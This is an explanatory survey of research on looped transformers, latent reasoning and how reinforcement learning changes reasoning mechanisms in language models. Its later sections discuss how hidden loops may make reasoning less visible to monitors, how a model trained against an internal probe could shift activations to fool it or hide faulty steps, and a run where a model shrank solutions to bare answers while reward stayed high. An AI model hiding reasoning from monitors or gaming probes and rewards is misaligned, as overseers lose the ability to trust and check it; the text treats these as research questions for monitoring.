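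The best results came from varying the number of loops. For each batch of training questions, the researchers drew the number from a Poisson distribution and kept it between two and eight. The model trained this way needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops. It then learned chains of up to 19 hops much faster, taking thousands of steps per hop. A checkpoint that had learned 20 hops passed 90% on 21-hop questions after as few as 50 further steps on those questions alone. This suggests that most of the training goes into finding a rule for making one hop, which the model can then apply repeatedly.

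Looped models can also go beyond the chain lengths in their training data, but only if they run for more loops than in training. To compare models fairly, the researchers trained several on the same chains of up to 12 hops:

| Loops in training | Longest chain with extra loops at test time |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14 hops |
| 8 | 19 hops |
| Random, 2 to 8 | 19 hops |

Models that had trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops.

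The result depends on starting weights that make each loop initially leave its input unchanged, which keeps training stable over many loops. With ordinary random starting weights, five runs of the same five-loop model differed widely, and at least one gained nothing from extra loops. Raising the maximum number of training loops to 12 or 16 also didn't consistently increase how far models could go beyond their training, relative to what they had learned.

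The results above come from data in which no two entities lead to the same one through the same relation. Chains therefore can't merge, and the model has to follow the whole sequence. The researchers added this constraint after an earlier version of the experiment, in which models trained on up to 40 hops did well at 80. That seemed far more impressive, but when the researchers patched activations in a 60-hop question, only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. Different chains had presumably merged along the way, so the end of the question nearly determined the answer.

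### Overthinking and when to stop

Extra loops eventually make a model's predictions worse, an effect called *overthinking*. Kohli and colleagues measured it with the logit margin, the score of the correct entity minus the highest score of any other token. The margin rose with each loop, peaked and then fell steadily, for both short and long chains. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline was enough to make the answer wrong. This limits how much extra loops can help a model solve longer chains.

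The decline was much slower in the model trained with random loop counts, probably because its training rewarded right answers after several different numbers of loops. Giving the model the original question again at every loop, a remedy from earlier work, did not solve the problem.

A model therefore needs a rule for when to stop. One rule compares the model's answer probabilities p after loop t with those after the previous loop and stops when they hardly differ:

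Σ pₜ log(pₜ / pₜ₋₁) < 0.01

This sum is the KL divergence. On its own, the rule often stopped too early, because the probabilities can stay almost the same for a loop while the model is still unsure. Kohli and colleagues therefore also required low entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread:

−Σ pₜ log pₜ < 3.00

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 3 corresponds to an even choice among about 20 answers, so the second condition excludes only very uncertain predictions. The combined rule still gave better accuracy, and the number of loops tracked the number of hops more closely.

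### Letting early layers read later ones

A model usually has to be trained to loop whole layers. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) instead adds a smaller path to existing models. The paper starts with questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", which LLaMA 2 7B should complete with "Leopold". Among 568 questions about people, the model preferred the right answer in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother Maria, in 42.4%.

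In the failures, the last position drew more strongly on the upper layers at the word "mother", which contain Maria as a finished answer to the one-hop question. Copying that answer at layer 28 of 31 leaves only a few layers to look up her husband, and it raises the score of "Maria" more than "Leopold". This partly supports Biran and colleagues' account that the first hop comes too late, but the bridge entity also competes with the answer.

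*Back attention* first runs the question through the whole model. A new attention component at a low layer then attends to the vectors from higher layers, at the same or earlier positions, and adds the result to the low layer's input. The model then runs again from that layer. This resembles back-patching, except that the model learns which vectors to move, and a researcher doesn't have to find the right pair of layers.

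On sums of two or three numbers, a one-layer transformer scored 83.8%, a two-layer transformer 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. Back attention was also added to the sixth layer of four pretrained models, and only the new component was trained. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 11.5% to 47.8% on two-hop questions and from 21.1% to 88.9% on a set of arithmetic problems.

These gains overstate the effect of the new path because they are measured against the same models before any tuning. Some of the improvement, especially in arithmetic, may come from practice with the question format. The Mozart example provides some evidence that the path itself matters. In that example, the last position learned to read layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother", where the diagnosis had located the missing information.

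### Better reasoning, worse recall

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained looped language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. Their baseline had 24 layers and a billion parameters. They compared it with models that stored fewer layers, some of which looped them to an effective depth of 24. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns are percentages of correct answers:

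| Model | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Math word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, once | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 layers, six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 layers, once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 24 layers, once, with similarity penalty | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

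The simple reasoning tasks include following short chains of variable assignments, such as a = 1, c = a, c = ?. A model that ran four layers six times did better on these tasks than a model with 24 different layers. But the looped models recalled fewer facts and predicted text less well than the 24-layer model. When models had the same number of parameters, looping improved every measure, so the weaker recall comes from storing fewer parameters, not from looping.

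A separate experiment supports this. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to memorize invented biographies and found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of information per parameter.

The last row of the table shows a way to avoid the trade-off. Saunshi and colleagues kept all 24 layers but added a penalty to the training loss for differences between each layer's weights and those of the layer four places above it. The corresponding weights ended up almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more. The model was therefore close to looped, but its layers could still store some different things. This was the best of five settings, and it improved on the baseline in every column. A weaker penalty reduced the simple reasoning score to 42.5%, and applying the penalty to layers 12 places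 apart lowered recall somewhat.

### Looped language models at scale

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. Two layers read the text, four layers loop, and two produce the output. The loop starts from a random state and receives the processed text e again each time:

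s(i) = R(e, s(i − 1))

During training, the number of loops varied at random around a mean of 32. At 32 loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. An earlier attempt failed because the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop. It predicted text equally well with one loop and with 32, so building a loop into a network doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use it.

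The finished model benefited from the extra loops. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it scored 34.8% with 32 loops and 0% with one, writing out its steps in both cases. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short text, eight loops were almost enough to reach its best score. The researchers also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the middle layers only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped model scored 9.0% on GSM8K and the other model 1.8%. On a science quiz that mostly requires recall, they scored 80.6% and 73.2%. The looped model did far more computation per token, so the comparison shows that extra computation helps at a fixed number of parameters, not that looping is more efficient.

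Zhu and colleagues trained two looped models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Both are smaller than Huginn but were trained on far more text, 7.7 trillion tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter model runs its 24 layers four times. It scored 82.4% on a set of competition math problems, compared with 59.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.4%, below Qwen3 4B's 73.2%. Ouro and Qwen3 had different training data, so the higher math score can't be attributed to the architecture alone.

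Their controlled experiments are better evidence. In one, models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing out steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a model that ran three layers four times scored 92.2%, compared with 34.8% for a model with 12 different layers and 11.0% for one that ran three layers once. Looped models also learned three-hop questions from fewer examples than models that ran the same layers once. *Learning from Recurrence* (November 2026) compared looped and unlooped models on real language data. After 50 billion tokens of the same additional training, every looped model beat an unlooped control on GSM8K and on a variant of it.

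Ouro also becomes less accurate when it runs too many loops. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 2.6-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning scored 3% with one loop, 70% with three, 65% with four (the number used in training), and 39% with eight.

Ouro has a learned stopping rule. After each loop t, a small component called an *exit gate* gives a probability λₜ of stopping. The model stops once the combined probability reaches a chosen threshold q:

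1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₜ) ≥ q

If λ is 0.3 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the combined probability of stopping rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and a model with a threshold of q = 0.6 stops after two loops. Without a correction, training tends to make the gate always stop at the last loop, because later loops usually predict better, so they receive more training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues counteracted this by rewarding a spread of stopping points. They then trained the gate separately to continue only when another loop would noticeably reduce the prediction error. On MMLU, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, close to its score with four loops.

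Looping reduces the number of parameters a model needs, but not its running time. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop adds a full pass through the shared layers, and that the stored attention data for earlier tokens grows with the number of loops. Some of this memory can be saved during text generation. Ouro could keep only the data from its last loop, a quarter of the total, with barely any change in its GSM8K score.

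### Continuous thoughts

A model can also reuse its layers by feeding its final vector back in as the next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) call this vector a *continuous thought* and their method Coconut. Unlike a written token, a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore them in parallel. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search.

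*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes the special training this method requires, in which continuous thoughts gradually replace the written steps. The training therefore starts from worked solutions, whereas the loops in Huginn and Ouro need only ordinary text.

Looped transformers may also need fewer sequential steps than continuous thoughts. According to Zhu and colleagues, deciding whether one node in a graph can be reached from another takes a number of continuous thought steps proportional to D, the number of edges in the longest of the graph's shortest paths. In their analysis, a looped transformer needs only about log₂ D loops, or about six when D is 64, because each loop can join paths at all positions at once and double their length. The proof assumes a simplified transformer in which every position can see every other, so it doesn't apply directly to language models.

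### What happens inside the loops

These benchmark gains don't show that a looped language model takes one reasoning step per loop. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such steps in Huginn with problems like 2 × 3 + 1, where the middle result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model multiplies first, 6 should become readable before 7. In 67 problems that Huginn solved, both numbers rose toward the top of the list of predicted tokens in the same early loops, and the answer usually ranked higher.

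This is only weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning, because the results depended heavily on the decoding method. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens decoded the vectors as words such as "friendships", but it gave digits when the researchers first passed the same vectors through Huginn's two output layers. After the first looped layer, the logit lens alone gave digits, and adding the output layers gave words. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning may exist in a form their tools miss, and suggest activation patching as a next step.

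The behavioral result is clearer. In Huginn, extra loops did not make up for the lack of written steps. When the model had to answer GSM8K problems without writing out any steps, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and then stopped improving. With written steps, it scored at least 24.9% on the same problems.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) compared eight models, including Huginn and four versions of Ouro. In six of them, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were already the model's top choice after the first loop and stayed so. Later loops mostly made the model more confident. Huginn was the exception. Its predictions changed gradually, and 90% of tokens settled only after 8 to 11 of 16 loops. Every model switched its predictions about as often on harder math problems as on easier ones.

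Ouro settles most tokens in one loop but fails at competition mathematics if it has only one, probably because errors accumulate. If one token in six would change with more loops, a solution of several hundred tokens will go wrong many times. The averages also include many easy tokens, such as the rest of a familiar phrase, and the later loops may matter most for the few tokens that a calculation depends on.

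Other findings also fit repeated refinement better than a sequence of distinct steps. Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads keep the same roles from loop to loop, and they cite work by Blayney and colleagues (2026) in which each loop repeats the processing stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once. But a layer that keeps the same role can still perform successive hops, as it does in the small models of Kohli and colleagues. Language models may perform successive hops mainly when a question requires them, and arithmetic problems with written solutions rarely require them.

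### Whether people can read the hidden steps

Each loop lets a model do more computation between one written token and the next, so its chain of thought may reveal less of its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest avoiding recurrent designs for this reason.

Zhu and colleagues reply that the hidden steps of a looped model are unusually easy to decode. In an ordinary transformer, the logit lens applies the output layer to intermediate vectors it was never trained on. In Ouro, every loop ends where the output layer is normally applied, and the model was trained to predict well after each loop. They argue that the decoded prediction therefore faithfully reflects the model's current state, while a written chain of thought may only justify an answer the model has already reached.

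The evidence comes from a test in which Ouro judged whether pairs of questions mean the same thing. Its answers after the second and fourth loops agreed on only 361 of 1,000 pairs, so the later loops did change the decision. But two random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. Agreement below that suggests that one loop leaned toward "yes" and the other toward "no", which could happen without reconsidering each pair. Monitoring the model also requires knowing why its answers changed, which the test doesn't show.

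A decoded prediction is only the model's best guess at the next token, so it conveys much less than a written explanation. The results from Huginn show that even this guess can be unreadable when the state passes through further layers before the output. Probes can extract more, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used them to predict from a looped model's internal states whether its answer would be right. A language model that read only the visible text predicted this about as well, so in that case the internal states added little information beyond the text.

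Huginn and Ouro still write out their solutions to difficult problems, so the loss of readability is limited for now. If future models write out less of their reasoning, researchers will have to test decoding more strictly, by changing a decoded intermediate result and checking that the answer changes to match. They can run such tests on small models because they know in advance which entity should link two facts. Someone monitoring a large model on an unfamiliar problem would first have to find out what the intermediate steps are.

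## How reinforcement learning changes reasoning mechanisms and can be guided by them

Reinforcement learning produced planning in the Sokoban network, although no reward depended on having a plan. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that write long solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and programming. Researchers have begun to study what this training changes inside the models, and some use internal measurements to decide which words of a solution should count more in training.

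### One reward for a whole solution

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Most of the experiments described here use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which judges each solution against the others in its group. If solution i receives the reward Rᵢ, its *advantage* is

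Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions to a problem are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

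Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so if a 1,000-token solution fails because of one wrong step, training discourages the sound steps just as much. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. Training is still correct on average, because the upward and downward pushes on a phrase that is equally common in right and wrong solutions cancel out. But this takes many samples, and until then the pushes add noise.

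### New attention heads

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared the circuits of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an Alibaba model for mathematics, before and after further training. They used a fast approximation to activation patching that scores every connection between two components u and v:

score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (average gradient at v's input)

The change is the difference in u's output between two prompts, and the gradient measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to v's input. The researchers kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections and then removed the weaker ones. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's circuit, which had 56 heads.

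| Further training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| On solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 32 |
| Fine-tuning on written solutions (OpenR1-Math) | 34 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 |

During fine-tuning, new heads accumulated. About half had appeared by step 100, and most remained to the end. Under GRPO, heads appeared and disappeared, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training adds heads and removes those that don't help, but the evidence for it is only that correlation.

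GRPO's lower learning rate might explain part of the difference, because fine-tuning used a rate 40 times as high on the same data. However, the GRPO run on GSM8K used a rate five times that of the other GRPO run and produced only one more head. The pattern also depends on the model. In Llama 3.2 1B, which is weaker at mathematics, GRPO produced many more heads after step 500, much as fine-tuning did.

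To test whether the new heads matter, the researchers set the outputs of five to ten heads to zero. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, removing new heads lowered the score on the 2025 AIME from 26.6% to 16.6%, while removing heads found only in the original model's circuit lowered it to 23.3%. The AIME has 30 problems, so the model solved three fewer in the first case and one fewer in the second. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing new heads raised the 2024 AIME score from 40% to 53.3%.

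Zeroing a head removes its constant contribution as well as anything it computes for a particular problem. In a pilot experiment with the smaller model, the researchers instead replaced the heads' outputs with averages. Doing this to either the new heads or the original heads lowered the score on another competition, the AMC, from about 60% to about 50%. This gentler test therefore provides no evidence that the new heads matter more.

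For GRPO, the researchers identified the heads that had emerged after 100 training steps on GSM8K and scaled their activations in the original model. Multiplying the activations by 1.3 raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 56% to 60%, but lowered the AIME and AMC scores. Halving them raised the MATH score to 63%, but reduced the 2024 AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%. The heads affect the model's performance, but making them more active doesn't consistently improve its reasoning.

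The prompts also make these heads hard to interpret. One prompt in each pair contained an opening typical of the original model, such as "To determine the", and the other contained one typical of the trained model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A head that only sets the style of the opening would therefore count as emergent. This method doesn't show what the emergent heads do, whereas researchers know what iteration heads retrieve at each step.

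### Tracking a fixed set of features

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed features instead of heads. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here 32 out of 12,288. If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single one on activations from the original model and all of its checkpoints. For each feature, they measured

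drift = mean activation after training − mean activation before

Only about ten features in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, changed substantially over 600 steps of GRPO. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the symbols that enclose formulas. The features that weakened responded to connecting text and to the objects and units in a problem.

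The reward in this experiment required the correct answer inside a specified marker. Du and colleagues therefore measured strict accuracy, which requires both, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the format. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations at layer 27, without training it:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the marker |
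|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Training more than tripled strict accuracy, but lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from formatting answers correctly. Steering toward the strengthened features reproduced this improvement, while steering in random directions did not.

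Training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate had a larger effect, raising lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98.3% of answers then had the marker. About 86% of the growth in the strengthened features had occurred in the first 50 steps, long before this gain in accuracy. Hu and colleagues describe other studies with a similar sequence, in which models quickly learn parts of a skill and then slowly learn the planning that links them.

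Du and colleagues also identified a group of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model reduced lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But forcing the arithmetic features to a high level in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The trained model kept these features active throughout a solution, whereas their activity faded in the original. This suggests that training helps the model sustain a calculation, and that a constant push in one direction can't reproduce this effect.

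These features account for slightly less than half of the variation in the activations, so a new mechanism could be in the rest. The main drift measurements also come from the last token before the solution begins, where a late layer mostly prepares the opening words. Changes in how the model calculates partway through a solution might not appear there. Tests that removed features gave clear results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but were inconclusive for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models.

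### New skills or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence comes from *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. In a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, as summarized by Hu and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their base models caught up when k was large. This means the base models could already solve the problems occasionally.

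Du and colleagues found the same on a small scale. They selected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the original model solved these problems 23.5% of the time on one attempt and 78% of the time within eight. It solved all of them within 64 attempts.

Prompting offers another test, because worked examples in the prompt don't change the model's weights. On GSM8K, they raised the original model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On MATH, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. Examples alone therefore produced nearly all of the gain on easy problems, but only about a third of it on harder ones.

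*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. The base model writes the solution, and steering vectors push it toward particular kinds of reasoning at moments chosen by heuristics from the reasoning model. The better this hybrid performs, the more of the difference between the two models is explained by when each kind of reasoning is used. The result depended strongly on whether the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating solutions.

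A successful hybrid shows that the base model can carry out the steps, but choosing when to use them may also require reasoning. To backtrack at the right moment, for example, a model has to detect that its current approach is failing. If the reasoning model chooses when to use each step, the hybrid's success doesn't show that the base model could have made those choices.

A high pass@k score doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 60% of the time. The untrained model would do about as well if it had 1,000 attempts and someone to pick out a correct one. The pass@k standard therefore counts the untrained model as already having the skill, even though it rarely solves the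 problem in one attempt.

GRPO also needs problems that the model can already solve at least occasionally, since a problem provides no signal if all 16 attempts fail. Once training has made the component steps more reliable, the model may occasionally solve problems that were previously out of reach, so GRPO isn't permanently limited to what the original model could do.

Hu and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) did find solutions after reinforcement learning that the base model did not produce. The survey suggests that the results differ because the models had learned different things beforehand. In artificial tasks, models that first learned the basic skills separately could combine them in new ways after reinforcement learning, while models that had learned from complete solutions generalized poorly. This resembles the two-hop experiments, in which a network needed both the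 individual facts and practice at combining them.

In the study by Du and colleagues, formatting may have spread before reasoning improved because marking the answer correctly helps on every problem the model can solve, while a method for one kind of equation helps only occasionally.

### Giving more credit to influential tokens

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong et al., 2025) uses attention to decide which tokens should receive more credit. The method first ranks the model's attention heads by how far back they attend on average. The 30% with the shortest range are called *local* heads, and the 30% with the longest range are called *global* heads.

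Their first measure is the windowed average attention distance. For a token at position t, it is

WAAD(t) = Σ a(t, s) × min(t − s, 10)

where a(t, s) is the attention that local heads at position t pay to an earlier position s. Suppose a token gives 70% of its attention to the token one place back, 20% to the one three places back and 10% to one 40 places back. Its WAAD is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.3. The value is usually low inside a stock phrase such as "by the way" and rises where a new phrase begins and the model looks further back. The researchers call the tokens at these points *preplan tokens*.

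The second measure, future attention influence, describes how much later text looks back at a token:

FAI(s) = average of a(t, s) for t from s + 10 to s + 100

FAI is calculated from the attention of the global heads. Tokens with high FAI are called *anchor tokens*, and are often definitions, intermediate results or decisions. About 53% of FAI peaks occurred at or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 37% expected by chance. Li and colleagues describe this as a rhythm in which the model prepares a step and then writes its anchor. Almost half of the FAI peaks don't fit this pattern, so it is only a tendency.

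To test whether anchors influence what follows, the researchers replaced single tokens with other likely candidates and let the model continue. In a problem about the cost of yogurt, changing "how much" to "how many" led the model to count packs of four instead of calculating the price of one yogurt. Changing "over 30 days" to "in 30 days" had no effect on the text that followed. Across 70 problems, the new text shared 53% of its content words with the original after a change to a high-FAI token, and 63% after a change to a low-FAI one. Changes to high-FAI tokens had the larger effect in 87% of comparisons.

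During training, the model writes its solutions as usual and then reads each one again in a single pass to measure attention. This adds 2% to 3.3% to the training time. The advantage of each token becomes

new advantage = γ × A

where γ is 1.5 for selected tokens and 1 for the others. One version selects the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI, and another selects tokens where WAAD changes most from one position to the next. A combined version selects anchors but transfers part of the extra credit if the anchor follows automatically from a recent preplan token. If half of it moves, for example, both tokens have a γ of 1.25.

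These are the average scores on five sets of mathematics problems for two Qwen3 base models, with limits of about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens:

| Tokens with extra credit | 4B, short | 8B, short | 4B, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| Those where the model was least certain | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Preplan and anchor, combined | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

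The combined version raised accuracy from 52.6% to 63.1% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target.

Choosing heads by their range gave the 4-billion-parameter model an average score of 39.2, compared with 36.5 when the attention of all heads was averaged. The paper gives the difference as 2.6 points. The ranking of tokens also matters, because giving extra credit to the bottom 40% reduced the larger model's score to 32.5.

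The method is sensitive to its settings, though. Measuring attention in the top, bottom or all layers instead of the middle ones made the smaller model score lower than it did with ordinary GRPO, as did using all heads. Selecting 20% or 60% of tokens instead of 40% removed more than two thirds of the larger model's gain. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so the gain from the best setting probably overstates how much the method would help on new problems.

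### Tracing information toward the answer

A token can attract attention without affecting the answer, for instance when it belongs to an approach the model later abandons. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowTracer, which gives credit only for attention along paths that reach the answer.

FlowTracer treats the tokens as points in a graph. The link from token i to a later token k has the strength W(i, k), the average attention that k pays to i. The method then works backward from the answer to calculate how much of each token's influence gets there:

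h(answer) = 1 and h(i) = Σ W(i, k) × h(k)

It uses these values to rescale the links:

W′(i, k) = W(i, k) × h(k) / h(i)

The rescaled weights of the links out of each token add up to 1, so no flow is lost at dead ends. Finally, FlowTracer divides one unit of flow among the question's tokens and sends it forward along these links.

Suppose tokens A and B both put 40% of their attention on the question, and the answer puts 50% of its attention on A and 10% on B. Then h is 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24 for the question. A carries 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.24, or 83%, of the flow, and B carries the other 17%. A and B would score equally on raw attention to the question.

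As before, the 40% of tokens with the most flow get a γ of 1.5. In the three settings of the table above, FlowTracer scored 39.4, 43.4 and 48.6. Dong and colleagues report larger margins, but over an attention-based method whose mathematics scores match those of Li and colleagues' WAAD-only version. FlowTracer beats the combined version by only 0.2 points in the two short settings, 1.3 in the long one and 0.1 on Countdown. Tracing whole paths therefore adds little for short solutions, though it may help more with long ones.

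The researchers also tested whether high-flow tokens matter to the answer. They blocked later tokens from attending to 20% of the tokens in a solution and let the model write the rest again:

| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

Blocking tokens gives better evidence than attention weights alone because it changes what the model can use. But tokens with high flow toward the answer also tend to receive a lot of attention, so blocking them removes more of the model's input. Comparing the effect with that of blocking tokens that receive as much attention but have less flow would test whether the paths themselves matter.

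### Higher scores and the right mechanism

Both methods improve test scores, but this doesn't show that they have found the tokens that carry the reasoning. An attention weight measures how strongly a head reads from a position, but the head's output also depends on the vector it copies from there. A large weight on a near-zero vector therefore adds very little. Averaging across heads loses more detail, and neither measure includes what the feed-forward layers do with the information.

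In the 4-billion-parameter model, giving extra credit only to high-flow delimiters, such as punctuation and line breaks, produced about three quarters of FlowTracer's gain over GRPO. The model scored 38.8 with this version, 37.6 when only high-flow words and other content got extra credit, 39.4 with the full method and 37.1 with GRPO. Perhaps the method mostly helps the model organize its solutions, which is also the main change that Du and colleagues found after ordinary reinforcement learning.

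Delimiters can still take part in the computation. In the path-finding transformer, commas served as working memory for partial paths. Patching the vectors at the punctuation positions would test whether punctuation does something similar here. Another useful test would compare FlowTracer with a rule that gives delimiters extra credit regardless of their flow. If that rule worked as well, FlowTracer's graph would be unnecessary.

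The size of the flow is also a poor guide to how much credit a token should get. Multiplying each token's advantage by its flow reduced the average score to 28.7, far below GRPO's. The researchers attribute this to a few tokens that carry most of the flow and dominate the updates, so they use flow only to rank tokens. Even with ranking, the weight had to be close to 1.5, since a weight of 2 reduced the score to 33.3.

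In the table above, simpler weightings have almost no effect, which supports the attention measures. But on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine a unique arrangement, choosing tokens at random raised accuracy from 83.9% to 89.3%. The combined version by Li and colleagues reached 93.5%, so more than half of its gain doesn't depend on finding the right tokens. Methods of this kind need a random weighting as a control. They also need repeated training runs, because a difference of one or two points may be chance.

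### Training a middle layer directly

These methods measure attention in the middle layers but still train the model's final output. Another approach trains a *middle-layer policy*, the next-token probabilities that the logit lens gives at a middle layer. The training objective is the same as in GRPO, except that it raises or lowers each token's probability at that layer. The update then changes only the layers up to that point and the output layer. If the lower layers become better at preparing the next token, the upper layers receive better input. A developer could train this way for a while and then go back to training the final output.

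Rewarding a middle layer for predicting the next token is risky because the layer may need to represent an intermediate result instead. In the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", that result is John Lennon. Rewarding the layer for predicting "Yoko" would strengthen a direct association with the answer and could displace the representation of Lennon, the bridge entity. The multiplication experiment avoided this problem because the researchers knew the correct running sum and trained two heads to predict it. Reinforcement learning evaluates only the final answer, so it doesn't specify which intermediate result a middle layer should represent.

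### When the signal becomes the target

It may seem natural to go further and reward a model for showing signs of good reasoning inside. Suppose a probe detects whether a model has formed a plan, and developers add its score to the reward:

total reward = correctness + β × probe score

If training rewards a model for a high score on a probe that detects planning, the model can raise the score by planning more. It can also move its activations in the probe's direction without using them to plan, which may take a much smaller change to the weights. The score would then rise but track planning less closely. Similarly, if developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects a faulty step, the model may learn to represent the fault in a way that the probe misses.

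This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Neural networks are especially vulnerable because they can carry readable information that has little effect on their answers, as the experiments that swapped parts of probe directions showed.

Even a checkable answer is an imperfect training target for reasoning. In one long run by Du and colleagues, solutions to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only the answer in its marker. It still wrote solutions of normal length for other problems.

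Weighting tokens is less risky because the internal signal isn't part of the reward. Li and colleagues treat γ as a fixed number in each update, so training doesn't directly push the model to pay more attention to any token. Whether a token becomes more or less likely depends on whether the answer was correct, and if the advantage is zero, attention has no effect on the update.

Weighting tokens by the attention they receive can make a word more common even if it contributes nothing. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, with advantages of +1 and −1, and the word "so" appears equally often in both halves. Under ordinary GRPO, the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel. But if later tokens attend strongly to "so" only in the correct solutions, it gets a weight of 1.5 there and 1 in the wrong ones. The average push is then (1.5 − 1) / 2 = +0.25, so the word becomes more common.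 Over a long run, this could fill solutions with words that accompany good reasoning, and attention to those words would become a worse guide to good reasoning. Researchers can check for this by repeating the replacement and blocking tests on later checkpoints, and by keeping some probes out of training.
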